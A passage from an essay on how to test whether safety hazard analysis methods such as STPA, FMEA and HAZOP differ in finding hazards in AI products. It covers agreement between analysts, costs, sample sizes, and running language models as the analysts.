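Using documents dated before the incident, models trained before it, and judges who see only rewritten findings would reduce these problems. Choosing less famous incidents would help even more. An AI company's internal records probably contain many incidents that no outside analyst has heard of, along with design documents written before they happened.

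### Whether the findings changed anything

A list of findings can have high recall and precision and still be useless. A more practical measure is the share of valid findings that led to a design change. If the company changes its product in response to six of team A's 30 valid findings and nine of team B's 24, the shares are 0.20 and 0.38, which favours team B.

This measure needs a rule about what counts as a change. In the radiotherapy review, analysts recommended new or changed procedures in 62 per cent of the studies, additional checks in 54 per cent and training in 44 per cent. Very few studies proposed redesigning a process to remove the source of the error. Most of the remedies added to the staff's workload, although one aim of introducing these methods to radiotherapy had been to make quality assurance more efficient. If researchers count every new checklist as a change, these analyses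 look very productive. A stricter rule would separate changes that remove a hazard from those that rely on people to watch for it.

Companies also choose changes for reasons other than safety. They may act on a trivial finding because the fix takes an hour, or reject a serious one because the fix would delay a launch. Hong and colleagues suggest that practitioners review unsafe control actions to decide whether and how to revise the controls around a machine-learning product. If researchers record the reasons for those decisions, they can distinguish findings the company thought were wrong from those it thought were too expensive to fix. They should also ask whether each change was already planned, because if it was, the finding did not cause it.

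The final question is whether the change reduced harm. Potts and colleagues regard better safety as the ideal test of a method, but they note that it would be difficult to separate the analysis's effect from everything else that affects safety. Serious harm is also rare. The cancer centre treated 750 lung patients in two years and recorded four minor radiation incidents, none of which harmed a patient. If a new safeguard halved the number of incidents from four to two, nobody could tell whether the safeguard or chance was responsible. An analysis might even increase reports by making staff more alert.

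Some AI products are easier to study because people use them often. The image-generator company could add a safeguard for a random half of its users and have reviewers examine a random sample of pictures from each half. If 40 in 10,000 pictures broke the rules without the safeguard and 20 in 10,000 did with it, the difference would probably not be due to chance. By tracing each successful safeguard back to the finding that led to it, the company could learn which method had prevented more harm. This would work for frequent and fairly minor harms. If a harm is rare or catastrophic, the company could not responsibly withhold the safeguard from half its users and would probably see too few cases to measure a difference.

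## Differences between analysts, cost, and the design of a fair test

In a healthcare study, three independent teams analysed the same case with AcciMap, a method that arranges the causes of an accident by level, from equipment up to government. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between the factors they found. If the second team had used a different method from the first, its 31 links would have looked like evidence that its method finds about twice as many links. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), this was one of only three earlier studies that checked how stable or accurate such methods are.

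The gap between two teams' results has two parts:

gap = effect of the methods + difference between the teams

A comparison with one team per method can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the teams. Suppose that teams using the same method on the same system differ in recall with a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap between two of these teams then has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2 = 0.21. In about a third of such pairs, one team will be ahead by 0.20 or more, even though both used the same method.

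One of STPA's better results may reflect the skill of the analyst who used it rather than the method itself. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), four analysts assessed the same hypothetical workplace, each with a different method: STPA, FRAM, Net-HARMS (used to find risks in a network of linked tasks) or EAST-BL (used to find what happens when a link between tasks, people or information breaks). Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the highest hit rate and the best overall score.

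### Measuring agreement

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, use definitions that separate three situations:

- Someone reruns an analysis with the same method.
- Different teams use the same method and the same data.
- Different teams have the same scope and objectives but choose their own methods and data.

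When researchers report that an STPA team and an FMEA team produced different lists, readers need to know how much two STPA teams would have differed. If two STPA teams share 40 per cent of their findings, and an STPA team shares 40 per cent with an FMEA team, the choice of method had no visible effect on the overlap.

Each analyst's consistency over time also matters. Researchers measure it by asking the same person to repeat the analysis after a few weeks. Someone who produces a different list the second time will also differ from colleagues, even if everyone understands the method the same way.

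An invented example shows how the usual measures work. Two analysts review 100 candidate hazards for the image generator and mark those they consider real. Analyst A marks 40 and analyst B marks 20. These include 15 that both mark, which leaves 55 that neither marks.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Value after adding 100 candidates that neither marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 15 / (15 + 25 + 5) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
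| Raw agreement | (15 + 55) / 100 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Hit rate | 15 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | 25 / 80 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Matthews correlation | see below | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Kappa measures how much two analysts agree beyond what chance would produce. If analyst A marks 40 per cent of the candidates at random and analyst B marks 20 per cent at random, they can be expected to agree on 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 of them. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the largest difference possible, which here is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

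The hit and false-alarm rates treat one list as the reference, here B's. A marked 15 of B's 20 hazards (hits) and 25 of the 80 that B left unmarked (false alarms). With A's list as the reference, the hit rate falls to 15/40 = 0.38 and the false-alarm rate to 5/60 = 0.08. The reference can also be the same analyst's later attempt, which gives a measure of reliability, or an expert's list, which gives a measure of validity. The Matthews correlation combines all four counts and doesn't depend on which list is the reference. With H for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses and C for correct rejections, it is

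(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

The last column of the table shows a weakness of these measures. Adding 100 far-fetched candidates raises kappa and the Matthews correlation and halves the false-alarm rate, even though both analysts' findings stay the same. Real hazard analysis starts without a list of candidates, so researchers have to construct one before they can count correct rejections. Overlap avoids this problem and is easier to interpret for open-ended lists.

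### What happens when people repeat an analysis

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, tested STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two separate occasions. The researchers measured how well participants' second analyses matched their first and how well their results matched an external reference, using hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

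Analysts identified the most risks with STPA. But reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the methods did not differ significantly in any of the analyses. On the scale in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is strong.

The method that found the most risks was not significantly more accurate, which is a reason not to judge STPA by the length of its lists. This finding also makes McCormack's result look less secure. However, the study compared STPA only with Net-HARMS and EAST-BL, which are also systems methods, so it doesn't show how STPA compares with FMEA or HAZOP. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the three methods are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

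*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* shows in more detail how analysts vary, though it concerns accident investigation. Thirty safety and human-factors practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. They used AcciMap, the newer AcciNet, and STAMP-CAST, which applies the accident model behind STPA to past accidents.

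| Matthews correlation | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With own earlier analysis (mean, 30 people) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| With other analysts (median, 10 people) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with each other significantly better when they used STAMP-CAST. The researchers suggest that the control structure and the simple list of control and feedback failures may explain this, which is encouraging for STPA because it also uses a control structure. But the participants received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors, and had to match each factor to a place in the diagram and classify it. Even so, they repeated only 43 per cent of their own classifications, on average, and 66 per cent of their placements. STPA analysts have to draw the diagram and think of the hazards themselves, so their agreement could well be lower.

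Carlucci and colleagues regard variation between analysts as a standard property of qualitative safety methods, including the older ones. Potts and colleagues note that researchers have found low reliability for some of the hazard analysis methods used in healthcare, including a version of FMEA. Low reliability in STPA therefore does not justify going back to FMEA, but it is a reason to distrust any comparison that uses only one team per method, whichever method does better.

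Experts also disagree when they only rate a hazard that someone else has found. Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 car-safety specialists, in three groups, to rate two events involving a driverless pod. The car industry's scale runs from QM, which requires no special safety measures, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. For a pod that drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups gave ratings of A, B and C. After some members changed groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM.

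The researchers then handed out rules that tied the ratings to speeds and distances. In the next round, the groups still gave three different ratings for each event. In the final round, after another change of members, they agreed on one of the two events, but by then people had also heard each other's arguments. Written rules alone will therefore probably not make judges agree on severity, so judges need to practice on examples before their ratings are used to weight findings.

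Combining several analysts' work can compensate for some of the variation between them. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, report high validity for Net-HARMS when they pooled the participants' analyses. However, the pooled list also includes everyone's false alarms. When methods are compared, the teams must be the same size, because five people using FMEA might outperform one person using STPA simply because there are more of them.

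### What an analysis costs

Companies choose between methods partly on cost, but little cost data has been published. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, at least gave each method the same amount of time. In 2021 they ran three one-day workshops on self-driving haul trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Every group spent 75 minutes, including the introduction, on each of four methods: a general hazard discussion called HAZID, a version of FMEA, a method called SAfER that examines how people make decisions, and STPA.

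The four methods produced similar information. Participants rated STPA the hardest to learn, at 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.78 for HAZID and 3.63 for FMEA. They rated its effectiveness at 3.83, between SAfER at 3.96 and FMEA at 3.70. These ratings are opinions formed after little more than an hour with each method, and pandemic restrictions kept the groups from finishing the analyses.

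Equal time also doesn't settle how much time to allow. Suppose that two methods yield the following numbers of valid findings:

| Time spent | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 (3.0 per hour) | 6 (1.5 per hour) |
| 8 hours | 15 (1.9 per hour) | 20 (2.5 per hour) |

A four-hour study would favour P and an eight-hour study would favour Q. STPA might behave like Q, because its analysts have to draw a control structure before they can look for unsafe control actions. Researchers can avoid an arbitrary cut-off by recording when each finding appeared and publishing the full curve of findings over time. A small company with one free afternoon can then look at the early part of the curve. A company about to release an image generator to millions of people should care more about the total, because missing a serious problem will probably cost it more than a few extra days of work.

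The comparison also depends on training time. Thomas recommends about 40 hours for STPA. If FMEA took eight hours to learn and either analysis took 16 hours per person, a team of three would spend 3 × (40 + 16) = 168 person-hours on its first STPA and 3 × (8 + 16) = 72 on its first FMEA, so STPA would take 2.3 times as much time. Over ten analyses, the average would be 60 person-hours for STPA and about 50 for FMEA, a ratio of only 1.2. An experienced facilitator adds to the cost and may be the hardest requirement to meet, since few people have years of practice with STPA on AI. A study that reports only the hours spent in analysis sessions leaves out both the training and the facilitator.

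### A test on the image generator

The image generator from the first section would make a suitable test system. It has learned components, ordinary software and two teams that depend on each other's information, so it has hazards that advocates of each method would expect their method to find. The test would compare STPA with HAZOP, which is a stronger alternative than a component FMEA because its guide words also apply to information passing between people.

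The same team can't fairly compare both methods on a single system. A team that has studied the image generator with HAZOP will remember the unread end of the prompt when it starts STPA. In the mining workshops, STPA always came last, after the participants had discussed the same operation for hours. That may have helped STPA, because they already knew the hazards, or hurt it, because they were tired and had little left to say. Reversing the order for half the groups would balance this effect between the methods, but each group's second analysis would still depend on its first. Researchers should therefore randomly assign separate teams to the methods.

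A third set of teams should work without a structured method. These teams would get the same documents and time, and would spend the training period on general safety engineering and past AI incidents. AI companies already rely on workshops and internal discussion, so comparing the other teams with these would show what each method adds to current practice. If STPA and HAZOP improve results by the same amount, a company should adopt whichever method its staff will use.

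#### How many teams

The team is the unit of analysis, because its members hand in one joint list, as the Stuttgart students did. A standard rule gives the number of teams needed for each method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation between teams. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

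| Difference (d) | Difference in recall, if the standard deviation is 0.15 | Teams per method | Teams in all three groups | People, in teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 100 | 300 | 900 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many teams. The standard deviation of 0.15 is a guess. In the Uber study, the hit rates that compared people with their own earlier work had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.14, but those people worked individually on a different task. A pilot study should measure the actual standard deviation.

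Researchers should also recruit more than the minimum. Of the 43 people who attended the first Uber workshop, seven withdrew before the second and another six left incomplete data, a loss of 30 per cent. If the new study lost the same share of its teams, it would need to start with 36 per method to finish with 25.

A fair test could use fewer teams if every team did a short exercise on another product before any training. Some of the later differences between teams will reflect ability that the exercise has already measured, and the analysis can subtract that part. If scores on the exercise and the main task have a correlation of 0.5, the number of teams needed falls by 0.5² = 25 per cent, from 25 per method to about 19.

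Each method also needs several facilitators. If one person leads all the STPA teams, the study still cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the facilitator's skill, however many teams take part.

#### What the teams receive

All teams of analysts should get the same description of the product as it stood on one date. It should cover the software, the training data, both teams, the specification and the monthly report, because earlier comparisons often gave STPA a wider scope than the other method. It should be in prose, because a diagram of controllers and feedback would do part of the STPA teams' work for them, as it did for the STAMP-CAST analysts in the Uber study, and a table of components and functions would do the same for the FMEA teams.

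The description would contain several types of planted flaws and the conditions that led to incidents the company has not made public. The judges would then have a set of known problems that no team has seen.

Every participant would have 40 hours of training, which should satisfy STPA's teachers, and 16 hours for the analysis. For 225 people this comes to 12,600 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Few companies would pay for that, but several universities could run the study as part of their safety engineering courses. The results would then apply to well-trained beginners. A smaller group of professionals could show whether experience changes the results, although with fewer people the study would detect only a large difference.

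Supporters of each method should approve its training material and the system description before the study begins, so that they can't later blame either for a disappointing result. All participants would take a test of their method after training, but the main analysis should include the teams that fail. If STPA is harder to learn, more STPA teams will fail, and excluding them would leave an unusually strong group of STPA teams.

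#### Scoring and registration

Judges would score the rewritten findings in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. If each of 75 teams produced 40 findings, there would be 3,000 to score. Two judges, each spending three minutes on every finding, would need 300 hours in total.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish a plan with one main comparison and one main outcome, such as the difference between STPA and HAZOP in recall of the serious known problems. They should also specify in the plan how they will match findings and how large a difference would matter in practice. With 25 teams per method and a standard deviation of 0.15 in recall, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.08 either side of the measured value. If the measured difference were zero, the interval would exclude an advantage of 0.12 for either method,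 but not one of 0.05.

Having many teams also allows a better test of the claim that STPA finds everything other methods find and more. A single STPA team may miss a flaw for reasons unrelated to the method. But if 20 of the 25 HAZOP teams find the flaw and only five of the 25 STPA teams do, STPA as people practise it is worse at finding that flaw. The same table of flaws would show whether STPA's extra findings concern interactions and feedback, as its theory predicts.

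One product can't represent all AI systems. The same teams could also analyse a coding agent, each using the same method for both systems, with half the teams starting on the agent and half on the image generator. This would add 16 hours per person without more training in the method, and would show whether teams that do well on one system also do well on the other. If one method did better on both systems, the case for using it generally would be stronger, although two systems are still a small sample.

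### Using language models as the analysts

With language models, running more analyses could add almost nothing to the budget. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate their 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. At two dollars a run, 100 runs for each of the three conditions would cost 600 dollars. Most of the budget would go to judging. Even with a limit of 40 findings per run, the judges would have 12,000 findings to score, which would take two people 1,200 hours in total at the same pace.

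Testing with models also removes the need for a separate human team for each method. A new session has no memory of the last one, so the same model can analyse the image generator with STPA and then, in a new session, with HAZOP, and researchers can compare the two results for each model.

The runs are not equivalent to teams, though, because a hundred runs of one model give a precise result for that model but little evidence about others. To draw a conclusion about language models in general, researchers have to treat each model as one unit, so five models give only five differences between the methods. If STPA did better in all five, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, provided that the models are independent, which they probably aren't because they were trained on much of the same text.

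Tetteh and colleagues come closest to this design with their STPA tool, which they ran on models from five companies. They fixed the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. This lets other people reproduce a run, but a study of variation has to change the seed, because repeating a run with identical settings adds little information. The tool applies only STPA, so the results compare models and prompts and give no evidence about how STPA compares with HAZOP, although they do show what could distort such a comparison.

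Differences in prompts can distort the comparison. Adding 21 principles for good analysis to the prompt raised the tool's average safety score on a set of adversarial tests from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. If the STPA prompt had been refined for weeks and the HAZOP prompt for an hour, the difference in refinement could decide which method did better. Supporters of each method should write its prompt, with the same time and the same practice system. The surrounding software also needs to be comparable. Tetteh's tool has a slot for every possible unsafe control action, so a fair HAZOP tool would need a slot for every combination of information flow and guide word.

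The choice of model also affects the results. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of those 21 principles and all eight of a second set that governs the tool itself. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent early jump to full coverage of the second set disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Because runs are cheap, researchers can easily try many variations and publish the most striking. Registering the plan in advance guards against this. Replacing the human judges with a model would cut the largest cost but is risky for now. When Tetteh and colleagues used a model to check their text-matching software, the two agreed with a kappa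 of only 0.39.

Prior knowledge is harder to control. A model told to use HAZOP was probably trained on the STPA handbook and many published analyses, and its output may draw on them without citing them. The condition without a structured method helps control for this. If a model finds the same problems when the prompt asks only for hazards, they came from its training and can't be credited to either method.

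A test of this kind measures how well a method works as an instruction to a model, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to have a model do its hazard analysis. It does not measure how the method helps a group of people. One participant in the mining workshops called drawing the control elements "a good way to get alignment" with the rest of the team, and a test on a model working alone can't measure that benefit. People also get tired, skip rows and forget cases they meant to return to, so guide words may help them mainly as reminders, which a model working through a complete set of slots doesn't need. Engineers who have spent two days on an analysis may also be more willing to act on it than engineers who receive a generated list.

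Model runs would still be worth doing before the human study, because they could expose an ambiguous system description, a planted flaw that is too easy to find, or a matching rule that the judges can't apply consistently. Once human teams had analysed the same description, researchers could check whether STPA and HAZOP each missed the same kinds of flaw with human teams as with models. If they did, later comparisons on new AI systems could use more model runs and fewer human teams.
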